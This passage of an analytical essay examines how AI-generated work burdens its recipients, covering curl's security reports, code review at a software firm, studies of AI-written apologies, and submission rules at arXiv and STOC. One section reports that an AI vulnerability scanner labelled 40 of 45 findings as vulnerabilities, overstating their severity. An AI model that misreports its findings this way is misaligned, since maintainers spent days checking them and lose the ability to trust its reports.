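Reports slowed in February, although the project still received some slop after moving to GitHub. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem by late April. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15 to 16 per cent, and more of the rest described genuine bugs that were not security flaws. The wording of almost every report showed signs of AI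 use. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and by late May the project was receiving more than one a day.

If each report takes 3.5 person-hours to check (three or four people for an hour each), and three arrived each week in 2025 and six in the spring of 2026, the team's weekly time spent checking reports would have risen from 10.5 to 21 person-hours.

| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
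| Share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Reports checked per confirmed vulnerability | 20 | 6.7 |
| Checking time per confirmed vulnerability | 70 hours | 23 hours |
| Checking time per week | 10.5 hours | 21 hours |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities per week | 0.15 | 0.9 |

The team now spends a third as much time checking reports for each vulnerability it confirms, but twice as much time checking reports each week. About another 43 per cent of the 2026 reports described ordinary bugs, and about 42 per cent described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Checking that last group would take about nine hours a week, compared with at most ten in 2025.

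The table also leaves out the work of fixing and documenting confirmed flaws, of which there were six times as many. Stenberg adds in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that better reports take longer to check. If they took three times as long, each confirmed vulnerability would again take 70 hours. He wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on reports, and that his wife had worried about his working hours for the first time.

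The slides also quote the company Contrast Security on an AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour checking each one would cost $128,000, so a finding costs about 9 cents to produce and $36 to check.

### Why the reports improved

Ending the rewards may have driven away people who would send any claim in the hope of $10,000, but it cannot explain why the number of reports doubled. Money alone had not caused the first flood of reports, since other open-source projects that paid for them, such as Ruby and Rails, had flat or slightly falling numbers in the year before curl's rewards ended, according to HackerOne. The change of platform probably mattered little in the long run, because slop stayed rare after curl returned to HackerOne.

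Stronger models are the most likely main cause of the improvement. In April more than twenty other projects told Stenberg, who had only asked informally on social media, that they too were getting more reports of better quality. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Among reports that visibly involved AI and that maintainers had ruled on, the share judged valid rose by about 5 percentage points a quarter. That rise happened across many projects, so curl's own decisions cannot explain it.

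The people sending reports may also have changed. Engineers at the security company Aisle spent about a year searching curl's code with AI tools, and Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits them with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group. He describes Aisle's staff as skilled and says they back up their findings and have contributed dozens of changes to the code. Because rewards, platform, models and reporters all changed within a year or so, the record cannot show how much each one contributed.

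### Forty-five findings labelled as vulnerabilities

In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported one of the worst flaws found in curl for a long time. Under unlikely conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. The researcher found the flaw with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The team later signed up for the service, and on 5 November it received an e-mail announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity.

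Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team judged five findings to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

Of the 45 findings, 41 described a real problem, but 40 were wrongly labelled as vulnerabilities. Because the team treats possible vulnerabilities as urgent, maintainers "worked fiercely" for days to reach a verdict on all 45. The same e-mail listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs, and almost two weeks later nobody had analysed them. If the scanner had labelled the 36 bugs correctly, they could have waited too. At 3.5 hours each, assessing the 36 bugs would have taken 126 hours.

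Part of the gap exists because the team had recently started to treat far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs, when it might once have called them low-severity vulnerabilities. Many AI findings involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, or failures so obvious that any programmer would notice them at once.

People exaggerated severity before AI as well. Stenberg says it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem, and that researchers labelled every report critical because of the top reward. The team therefore could not use the label to judge severity. A model can now add a detailed and mostly correct explanation, so the reader has to understand the whole bug before rejecting the label.

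### Who found the bug and who explains it

Some people have urged Stenberg to ignore any report that involves AI. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that this would leave curl's users exposed to real vulnerabilities. Readers who skip a machine-written blog post mostly bear any loss themselves, but a security team that ignores a report may put other people's computers at risk. Some curl developers also have contracts to provide secure releases to paying customers.

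In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that it rarely matters to the team whether a person or an AI found the problem. But he wants a person to write the first paragraph, explaining in a few sentences what is wrong and what harm it could do. He says anyone who cannot do that has not understood the flaw and should work on it further before reporting it. This applies Oxide's argument for human prose to a single paragraph. The paragraph also reduces the effort of reading the reports, which now run to hundreds of lines and often explain the same thing several times.

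The rest of the report can be evidence, whoever wrote it, if the team can test it. In Liu and colleagues' data, the odds that maintainers found a report valid were 2.25 times as high if the reporter had used AI to reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times as high if the reporter had used it to diagnose the cause. A report that would otherwise have a one-in-four chance of being valid would have a 43 per cent chance in the first case and a 32 per cent chance in the second. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference.

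These are only correlations, and people who reproduce a bug may be more careful in other ways. Maintainers also rejected 24 per cent of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Even a working reproducer doesn't show how much the bug matters to users, which depends on how they use curl. Most of the 45 findings were wrong on this point.

### Rationing the team's attention

The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Its members relaxed, reviewed neglected contributions and worked on features again. No company that uses curl responded by buying a support contract, which would have kept help available during the break.

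Reports surged again in the autumn, and for several days in October about ten arrived each day. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should report low- or medium-severity flaws on GitHub, where anyone can read the reports. The team accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws. It does not expect each report to take less work, but hopes that more people will share the work.

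By late November 2026, the curl project had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and volunteers were fixing reported bugs, many of them with help from AI. However, Stenberg has to review their work, and in *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 he complains that some contributors paste in a long "word salad" from a model, perhaps because they do not understand their own change. Each contributor may now have only two proposed changes open at a time, with or without AI.

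The project had published 45 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-September and published another 24 in October. According to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, 19 more were due with the next release four days later, which would make 88 for the year. This is a real gain in security, but most of the flaws are minor, and many AI findings concern problems that no user had run into. The team also received 25 more low-severity findings from Anthropic's scanner that week and decided not to look at them until after the release.

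### A company that doubled its code changes

Curl's team kept checking every report and ran short of time, but a company with the same problem can check less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The average rose from 21 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

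The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. The changes were also larger than before, so people had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Comparing developers with their own past and with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a gain of roughly one and a half times to AI. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at the same time, so the data cannot show whether AI caused it.

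Part of the gain depended on extra work by reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total had also tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84 per cent of changes.

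The steady revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the unreviewed code was sound, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. The company's machines can also test much of the code, unlike a memo or a security report. He and colleagues did not measure security flaws, failures in use, or how hard the code will be to maintain.

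## Apologies, thanks and other personal messages

When a friend apologizes for forgetting a birthday, the recipient wants to know whether the friend minds having forgotten. Both people already agree on the facts, and "I'm sorry, I should have remembered" is just as correct if a model wrote it. The recipient can't test the apology the way a maintainer can run the code in a bug report, so the effort the friend put into the words is part of the evidence. That effort matters here mainly as a sign of care, and little as a sign of ability or understanding.

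### Judging things by the hours they took

People use effort to judge poems and paintings as well as friends. In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and three colleagues used the term "effort heuristic" for people's tendency to rate a thing more highly when they think it took longer to make. In their first experiment, they told some readers of a poem that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and told others 18 hours. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more and thought a magazine would pay more for it.

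In the second experiment, participants compared two paintings by the same artist. Half heard that one had taken 4 hours and the other 26, and the rest heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they believed had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did. In the third experiment, people rated medieval armour from a picture after being told that a blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours making it. The stated hours affected ratings more when the picture was blurred, presumably because people rely on effort when they cannot see quality. Sincerity is at least as hard to judge as quality in a blurred picture, so effort should count for a lot when people judge an apology.

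The evidence is weaker for texts, however. *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the work, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. They confirmed the result for the paintings but not for the poem, and a second, revised attempt with the poem gave mixed results. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) found that the conclusions people draw from the same hours of work depend on whether they think good art takes effort or talent. Someone who believes in talent may see 18 hours on a short poem as a bad sign. People are less likely to judge an apology this way, since few expect talent to make apologising quick.

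### The same apology with and without a label

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how people react when they learn that a personal message involved AI. American participants imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend, John. In one version, a community meeting harshly criticised changes John had suggested to the participant's plan, and John sent an apology. In the other, John was in charge, the participant had suggested the changes, and John sent a message blaming the participant. Half the participants also saw the line "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". The messages were otherwise identical, and GPT-4 had written all of them.

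In the first study, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of both. Ratings of 8 and 2 give a score of 0.8, so the message is good evidence that John is warm. Ratings of 5 and 5 give 0.5, so it is not evidence either way.

The apology averaged 0.75 and the accusation 0.39 without the label, but both averaged 0.50 with it. On this measure, labelled messages did not help recipients tell warm senders from cold ones. The apology's score clearly fell, but the accusation's rise was small enough to be due to chance.

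The second study, with 280 people, added a message of thanks and a boast. This time participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7 on traits such as kind, trustworthy and unfriendly (with scores for the negative traits reversed).

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Accusation | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |

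The label made John seem about a point less warm when he apologised and 0.8 points less warm when he gave thanks. The small rises for the accusation and the boast could be chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI help makes an accusation seem less cold, but these results don't support that. They rule out a drop of more than about 0.4 points for the two unpleasant messages, so readers were not simply rating John lower for using AI.

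The table also shows how much readers learned about John from his choice of message. Without labels, they rated him 1.75 points warmer when he apologised than when he accused. With labels, the gap was 0.53. The gap between thanking and boasting shrank from 1.51 to 0.45, so both gaps fell by about 70 per cent. The label's general effect was to lower ratings of John's competence, from 4.70 to 4.09 on average across all the messages.

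Khadpe and colleagues explain the loss of warmth by arguing that putting a feeling into words takes work, and that this work convinces the recipient the feeling is real. Their participants' answers support this only in part. Participants gave 145 reasons why John had used AI. In 73 he wanted help finding the right words, in 30 the subject was delicate, and 33 concerned saving time or laziness. Nine suggested that he did not care about the other person. Most participants seem to have pictured John struggling with the message, which is a kind of effort.

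The label may have worked in a simpler way, by leaving readers unsure which "parts" of the apology AI wrote. If the model supplied "I guess I messed up", that sentence is poor evidence of what John thinks, even if he worked hard on the rest. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the one about effort.

Ratings of an imaginary John do not show how people would treat a real one, but two other experiments did ask about forgiveness. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) describes a study by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology written with AI help less sincere and were less willing to forgive its sender. The penalty was smaller when the sender had used AI only to translate or to correct grammar. In a study by Lim and colleagues, people were also less willing to forgive a company for a data breach when ChatGPT had helped write its apology. The smaller penalty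 for help with language matters to anyone apologising in a second language, and it suggests that recipients care more about whose thoughts they are reading than about who corrected the grammar.

### When the sender does not mention AI

Real messages rarely come with a label saying whether AI wrote them. In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an e-mail of about 230 words from someone called Alex. The e-mail was a thank-you from a close friend, an application to be their nanny, a cover letter for an analyst's job or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT wrote all four, and the researchers edited them minimally.

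The researchers told one group nothing about how Alex had written the e-mail. They told another that Alex had written it word by word, and a third that Alex had generated it and changed nothing. They told the fourth group that it could be either, and that they had no way to know. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, diligence and thoughtfulness, and the researchers combined the ratings on a scale where zero is roughly the average.

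| What the recipients knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who did not know whether Alex had used AI judged Alex just as favourably as people who knew that Alex had written every word. They do not seem to have considered that Alex might have used it.

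The ratings from the uncertain group allow an estimate of how suspicious they were. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average:

impression = (1 − p) × impression if human + p × impression if AI

where p is the chance the reader gives to AI. With the figures in the table, p is (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94), or about one in five. It was lowest for the cover letter, at 14 per cent, and highest for the nanny's application, at 24 per cent.

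Zhu and Molnar consider the guess of one in five too trusting, because 46 per cent of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that is the share of people who sometimes use AI, not the share of messages that AI writes. On average, participants had used it for messages on 2.25 days out of 14. If they sent about as many messages on those days as on others, and used AI for every one, it would have touched about 16 per cent of their messages. That figure includes messages AI only edited, whereas the experiment asked about e-mails it wrote entirely. One in five may therefore have been about right, or even too high. The ratings from the group that knew nothing are better evidence of naivety, because they imply no suspicion at all.

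Zhu and Molnar suggest three reasons for this trust, besides people not thinking of AI at all. First, few people in 2024 had received a convincing message and later found out that a model wrote it. General ignorance about AI is a less likely reason, because people who knew more about it were no more critical of Alex. Second, a false accusation may seem worse than being fooled, so people give the sender the benefit of the doubt. Third, people may not want to believe that a sender used AI, especially someone close to them. Participants thought that 42 per cent of Americans had ever used AI for a message, but only 34 per cent of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues.

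### Why senders keep quiet

On these ratings, a sender who has used AI does much better by not mentioning it. A sender who admits that a model wrote everything scores −0.94, while one who says nothing scores 0.43, or 0.13 if the recipient wonders whether AI was used.

People who write their own messages have no reason to say so, so a message that doesn't mention how it was written doesn't look suspicious. People who knew that Alex had written the e-mail unaided thought no better of Alex than people who knew nothing about how it was written. Saying "I wrote this myself" becomes useful once recipients begin to wonder, but anyone can say it, whether or not it is true.

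The main reason to admit using AI for a personal message is the risk of getting caught. If admitting it lowers a friend's opinion of the sender by 1 unit and being found out lowers it by 3, hiding it does less damage on average as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. Between friends who talk often, the chance may be higher, and lying about it is likely to do more damage than not mentioning it. In *Turing Fatigue*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki imagines a girl who gives her mother a birdhouse she says she made in shop class. A hardware chain's price tag falls out, and the girl still insists that she built it. Zaki thinks people who send machine-written messages should admit it and accept some loss of trust as fair, given the time they saved.

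### Learning about AI after reading

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), a study from Japan, comes closest to an experiment on what happens when a writer is caught using AI. In it, 261 people each read four texts and rated the supposed author of each one. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, highlighted the sentences supposedly affected, and asked for the ratings again. In fact GPT-4o had written all the texts, apart from small corrections by a Japanese speaker, and the highlighted sentences were chosen at random.

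The more AI use the researchers disclosed, the lower readers rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the less they wanted further contact. The drops were largest for messages between people who know each other, such as a letter of thanks or a note to a friend in hospital. On a seven-point scale, caring and likability fell about half a point more for these messages than for factual texts such as encyclopedia entries, and trustworthiness fell about a third of a point more.

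By contrast, ratings of the writer's competence fell by about 0.3 points less for personal messages than for factual texts. Nakano and colleagues call this a boost, but their estimates imply that readers still thought the writer less competent than before. The study has no separate result for apologies because it grouped an apology letter with a political speech and a comment on a news article as persuasive writing.

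Readers' explanations give a better idea of what bothered them. Nakano and colleagues classified 155 explanations for the personal messages. In 29, readers objected that AI was out of place in such a message, and in 22 that the text had lost its warmth or sincerity. One reader who learned that AI had contributed 30 per cent of the letter to the friend in hospital had "just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". As with John, few readers objected to a lack of effort, which came up in only ten explanations. These complaints overlap, though, because people who find a message insincere may be thinking of how little effort its sender made.

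Across all the texts, readers complained of laziness mostly when told that AI accounted for a large share of the text. Of the 103 explanations that mentioned laziness, 77 came from readers who had been told the share was at least half. Of the 183 that described AI as a reasonable assistant, 125 concerned smaller shares. However, at least one reader doubted the sincerity of the apology letter after learning that AI accounted for just 10 per cent of it. Readers who knew more about AI objected less to its use.

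In 132 explanations, readers complained that the style was mechanical or unnatural. They had read the same sentences minutes earlier, and the highlighted sentences were no more machine-written than the rest. This suggests that readers who dislike the idea of AI look for flaws in the prose afterwards. The study's format probably also exaggerated the changes in ratings, because readers rated the author both before and after hearing about AI and could guess what the researchers expected.

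### Asking a model what to say

All of this evidence concerns wording, but people also ask a model for advice on what to say and then say it themselves. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice about their relationships. When others did the same, most saw it as a sign that the other person was trying. One woman who discovered that her mother was asking a chatbot how to talk to her said she "almost wanted to cry right then", because her mother was working so hard to get closer to her. A few participants thought it insincere, and one called it taking a shortcut.

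In these accounts, the model often helped participants understand the other person. A woman who had lost all her money to a scam felt that her parents blamed her. The chatbot suggested that they were worried, and she later told them how their reaction had made her feel, which eased the tension. Several participants turned to AI only after their own ideas or their friends' advice had failed. They generally disliked the AI's wording and thought it unsuitable for friends and partners, but they were happy to let the AI write polite messages at work.

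These interviews do not contradict the experiments. A friend who spends an evening with a chatbot working out why a remark hurt, without having it write any of the apology, has put in the effort that an apology is meant to show. Typing "write an apology to Sam" takes so little effort that even a thoughtless friend would do it.

The participants also had a personal interest in the answer, since all of them used AI this way. Wan and Hwang asked them in general terms about other people using AI to help them communicate, so some may have been thinking of advice and others of drafting. A recipient usually can't tell which kind of help the sender got. The daughter was moved because she found out what her mother had been doing, but a recipient who learns only that AI helped may assume the sender made much less effort.

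### The recipient's time

The ratings in these experiments measure what people thought of the sender, not how much time or attention a message takes from its reader. Khadpe and colleagues, and Zhu and Molnar, showed every group the same wording, so AI could not have made one group's message longer or harder to read than another's. None of the researchers reported how long people spent on a message or how long they wondered about it.

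If only time is counted, a personal message is one of the easiest cases to make for AI. Alex's e-mail has one reader and takes about 54 seconds to read at the speed that Cekini and colleagues predicted for machine-written articles, so a sender who saves five minutes on it has almost certainly saved time overall. This comparison leaves out the recipient's loss, which is that the thanks no longer show whether the friend was grateful.

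A few of the results bear on the reader's time. In 87 of the 929 explanations that Nakano and colleagues classified, readers credited AI with making a text clearer or better, which should make reading easier if they were right. Zhu and Molnar's uninformed readers showed no sign of suspicion, so undisclosed AI probably takes no extra attention from people like them until something gives it away.

Zaki has become a suspicious reader. He says he now checks everything he reads for signs of a machine, and finds it tiring. He knows of no research on how much this constant checking tires people. The nearest evidence is the finding by Prajod and colleagues that a one-line notice about AI made people look longer at news articles. Zaki advises writers to keep their odd phrasing because it shows that a person wrote the text, but he notes that some people now add typos to machine-written text to hide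 where it came from.

Khadpe and colleagues also expect that if AI makes warm words easy for everybody, people may have to send more and warmer messages to make the impression that a plain note used to make. The signalling model predicts the same escalation for polish. Recipients would have more to read, but nobody has measured whether this is happening in private messages. A recipient who doubts a friend's apology can also ring the friend, which takes longer than reading it, but friends may not count a phone call as lost time.

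## Submission limits and required explanations at arXiv and STOC

An organisation that receives thousands of papers a month cannot phone every author, so it has to set rules for everyone who submits. In the autumn of 2026, the preprint site arXiv limited how many papers one person may submit. STOC (the Symposium on Theory of Computing), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set its own limit that autumn and required authors to explain their papers on video.

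### Two papers a month

arXiv does not referee papers. Volunteer moderators check that each one looks like original research in the right category before the site posts it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, recalls that before AI there was a practical limit on how fast people could write independent papers, so moderators restrained only those far above it. The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Those 40,363 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

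Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three in progress at any time. Boboris calls the rule a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The limit applies across all subjects and counts papers that moderators reject, but not papers that a co-author submits, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes on a social network for mathematicians. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

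Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 per cent more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3 per cent a month over the previous two years. One month's total is a poor test of the cap, though, because nobody knows how many papers authors would have submitted without it. If the cap cut 1,000 people from four papers a month to two, it would remove 2,000 papers from the monthly total, and two months of ordinary growth would more than replace them.

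Submission limits might help moderators even if the total number of submissions keeps rising. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can delay good papers by days or weeks.

### What a cap sorts

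A submission cap makes authors choose among their own papers. Suppose a strong author finishes eight papers with quality anywhere between 50 and 100, and a weak author finishes eight between 0 and 50. Without a cap, moderators receive 16 papers with an average quality of 50. If each author may submit only two and picks the best, moderators receive four papers with an average quality of 67.

However, both authors have sent two papers, so readers can't tell from the number which author is stronger. In Spence's terms this is a pooling outcome. The six papers that the strong author holds back average 69, compared with 42 for the weak author's best two. The gain also disappears if the authors can't judge their own work.

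Avasthi (2026) objects to losses of this kind. She argues that arXiv has set the monthly supply of science by its volunteers' hours, even though people working with AI can now get from a question to a result in days. She explains at the top of the post that she had Claude organise her grievances into a draft, argued with it and revised the result. Her objection is sound for the strong author, whose backlog would grow by six papers every month. But moderators' hours already limited the flow before the cap, through the delays Dietterich describes, and the cap shifts some of that waiting from everybody to the people who submit most.

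The limit also reduces the benefit of splitting one study into several thin articles, a practice that Gault reports has increased at arXiv. Because rejected papers count toward the limit, an author who has half of their papers rejected by moderators can expect to post one a month instead of two.

The machine learning conference ICLR set a much looser cap of 20 papers per author for its 2027 meeting. ICLR explains that fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had exceeded 20 the year before, that many of them had acceptance rates well below average, and that none had more than 20 papers accepted. Had the cap applied that year, authors who could predict which of their papers reviewers would accept could still have submitted all of them.

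ICLR also limits newcomers to one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20 per cent of the 2026 submissions had no such author. Editors rejected a quarter of these without review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. But ICLR says many of these submissions were excellent. The rule sorts people by experience, which is only a rough guide to a paper's quality.

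Neither limit prevents a surge in submissions when many people each send one paper. STOC's committee reports that ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 for 2026.

### A talk to the camera

STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in early November, just after the deadline. Submissions had more than doubled despite the rules, while submissions to SODA and ITCS, two theory conferences with earlier deadlines, had grown by 50 and 66 per cent.

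Nobody may be an author on more than five STOC submissions. Authors give their names, and the organisers post every paper publicly. Within two weeks of the deadline, the authors must upload a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be lower than 1,665. The committee is concerned that people can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding them, and would then be unable to answer basic questions at the conference.

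STOC had to fit its rules around arXiv's. Its original call for papers told authors to post each submission on arXiv first, but arXiv's new cap would have limited each person to four papers between 1 October and the STOC deadline of 2 November. In the later version, the organisers post the papers themselves.

The video is closer to a costly signal than the cap is, because explaining a proof is easier for someone who understands it. Suppose any author would spend up to 15 hours of work for a chance of acceptance. An author who understands the paper needs four hours to prepare and record the talk. An author who doesn't understand it would first need 40 hours to learn the proof, and so withdraws. If the result is important enough to make the chance worth 50 hours, the second author will learn the proof, and the conference will get a speaker who can explain it, as the committee wants.

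The video requirement works only if nobody can fake the talk. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, which published *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), thinks that generating a convincing video of an author is still too expensive and that viewers would easily notice a script written by AI. He may be right about viewers who know the subject. But the talk is recorded, so an author can rehearse, read from notes and start again, and nobody interrupts with a question. If a model's script cuts an unprepared author's work from 40 hours to three, unprepared authors will send videos as well as prepared ones. A live conversation is much harder to prepare for because the reader chooses the questions.

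STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that reviewers need not watch the videos but may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor, though production quality is not supposed to count. Fortnow worries that the videos will hurt non-native English speakers and may strengthen reviewers' unconscious biases. AI had made written English less of an obstacle for these authors, and the video brings back some of the disadvantage. He also thinks the limit of five submissions may hurt students with a productive adviser, because the adviser could reach the limit with other papers.

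Publishing authors' names puts their reputations at stake, since anyone can look up what they submitted, including rejected papers. But reviewers now know from the start whose work they are reading. If they behave like the readers in Kuhle's model, they will check papers by people with middling reputations and neglect those by unknown authors. ICLR avoids part of this problem by hiding names during review and revealing them afterwards, even for rejected papers.

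### Fees and suspensions

A submission fee is the same for every paper, so it discourages weak work only when weak work is less likely to be accepted. Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000 to any author, and reviewers accept 40 per cent of strong papers and 5 per cent of weak ones. Submitting a strong paper is then worth $400 on average and submitting a weak one $50, so any fee between those amounts deters only weak submissions. If reviewers can't tell the two apart and accept 20 per cent of each, both are worth $200, and any fee that deters one kind also deters the other. A fee therefore works only if reviewers check papers carefully, which is the work it is supposed to reduce.

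A submission fee also sorts authors by wealth. A funded laboratory can easily pay $100, but a student for whom each dollar matters five times as much will treat the fee like $500 and not submit even a strong paper. The curl project decided against fees partly to stay open to everyone. A fee would also not deter people who overrate their chances.

A penalty for bad work better separates careful authors from careless ones, because good work rarely incurs it. In May 2026 arXiv announced that it would suspend people for a year if they submitted careless AI output. CERN Courier reports that arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection program and readers' complaints. After the suspension, some authors can submit only papers that have already passed peer review, typically until they have submitted three.

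If moderators catch 30 per cent of careless papers and wrongly punish 1 per cent of careful ones, a careless author is 30 times as likely to be punished as a careful one. The threat is weak for somebody who wants one paper on a CV and doesn't plan to submit again, but even a 1 per cent chance of losing access for a year may worry a careful author who depends on arXiv.

### Letters of recommendation

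Readers can also rely on someone else's reputation. Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton business school, argues in a column for Knowledge at Wharton that recommendation letters remain useful signals even when AI drafts them, because they were never hard to write. Many referees use a template or ask the candidate for a first draft. The letter shows that a former employer or teacher agreed to vouch for the candidate, and employers will soon ignore letters from a referee who recommends unsuitable people.

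Suppose a referee gains 2 units from a candidate's gratitude and loses 10 if an employer stops trusting them. A good candidate disappoints one employer in ten, so the expected loss is 1 and the referee agrees to recommend them. A weak candidate disappoints half of them, so the expected loss is 5 and the referee declines. AI doesn't change this calculation, because it affects only the time needed to write the letter. But a referee who will never deal with the employer again loses nothing by recommending everybody.

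Kessler and Sara Heller tested letters by randomly choosing which young people who had taken part in New York City's summer jobs programme would be eligible for one. Supervisors then picked out those who deserved a letter and answered a short survey about each, and the researchers turned favourable answers into letters. According to another of Kessler's columns for Knowledge at Wharton, young people with access to a letter had 4.5 per cent higher employment over the next year and 4.9 per cent higher earnings over four years. They also found jobs faster and stayed in them longer.

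Many never used the letter. When Kessler invited some of them to apply for a short job at the university, only 41 per cent of those with a letter included it. If letters help only the people who use them, and 41 per cent is typical, dividing the measured gains by that share puts the gains for users at about 11 per cent in employment and 12 per cent in earnings. Kessler's own estimate is 10 to 15 per cent for both.

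The trial is good evidence that a letter can work when the person vouching did not write it, but it did not compare AI-drafted letters with others. It also gives little support to the idea that referees are honest because their reputation is at stake, since a summer supervisor would probably never meet the shop manager who read the letter. The letters may have worked simply because supervisors knew something that employers did not and had no reason to lie, which is closer to believable cheap talk than to a costly signal. The supervisors' survey answers did track how ready people were for work, for example by favouring those with earlier experience.

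Kessler also says that employers turned to recommendations once applicants started using AI. He seems to be relying on Cui and colleagues' study of Freelancer.com, which measured work histories and ratings. These are a kind of vouching by past employers, but nobody on the site writes to a new employer on a freelancer's behalf.

Rules that require someone to vouch for an author are hardest on people without contacts. Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic e-mail address used to be enough. ICLR's newcomer rule has a similar effect, because newcomers can avoid it by adding a qualified reviewer as a co-author. ICLR's organisers admit that this tempts reviewers to lend their names to work they did not do. The limit of 20 papers is meant partly to restrict how often each reviewer can do so.

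### Whose time the rules use

The rules differ in how much of the reader's own time they take.

| Rule | Does it separate good work from bad? | Whom it may shut out | Time it asks of the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Only among one author's papers | Prolific authors with good work, and their students | None |
| Fee | If reviewers can already tell them apart | Authors without funding | Handling payments and disputes |
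| Recorded talk | If a script can't replace understanding | Nervous speakers and those with weak spoken English | Up to half an hour |
| Live explanation | Usually, if the reader knows the subject | The same people, and those who can't attend | As long as the speaker's |
| Vouching | If the referee is informed and honest | People without contacts | A minute or two |

At 25 minutes each, the STOC videos would take nearly 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours per person if the 99 committee members divided them. A video saves a reviewer time only if it replaces more than 25 minutes of work on the proof. The decision to make papers public could save more time, because it lets reviewers check proofs with a language model without breaking confidentiality. Fortnow says recent models have become much better at checking proofs.

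Neither arXiv nor STOC seems to have published figures on how much time its readers spent before and after the new rules. At arXiv, the number of support tickets per paper would be a useful start. But if that number fell, authors might just have sent their extra papers to journals or other sites, where somebody else has to read them.

The STOC committee describes its rules as experiments it will learn from. It will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027. Because it introduced all the rules at once, for every paper, a comparison with earlier years cannot show which of them helped. ICML's organisers avoided this problem by randomly assigning papers to different reviewing policies, and STOC could have done the same by giving only some reviewers access to the videos.

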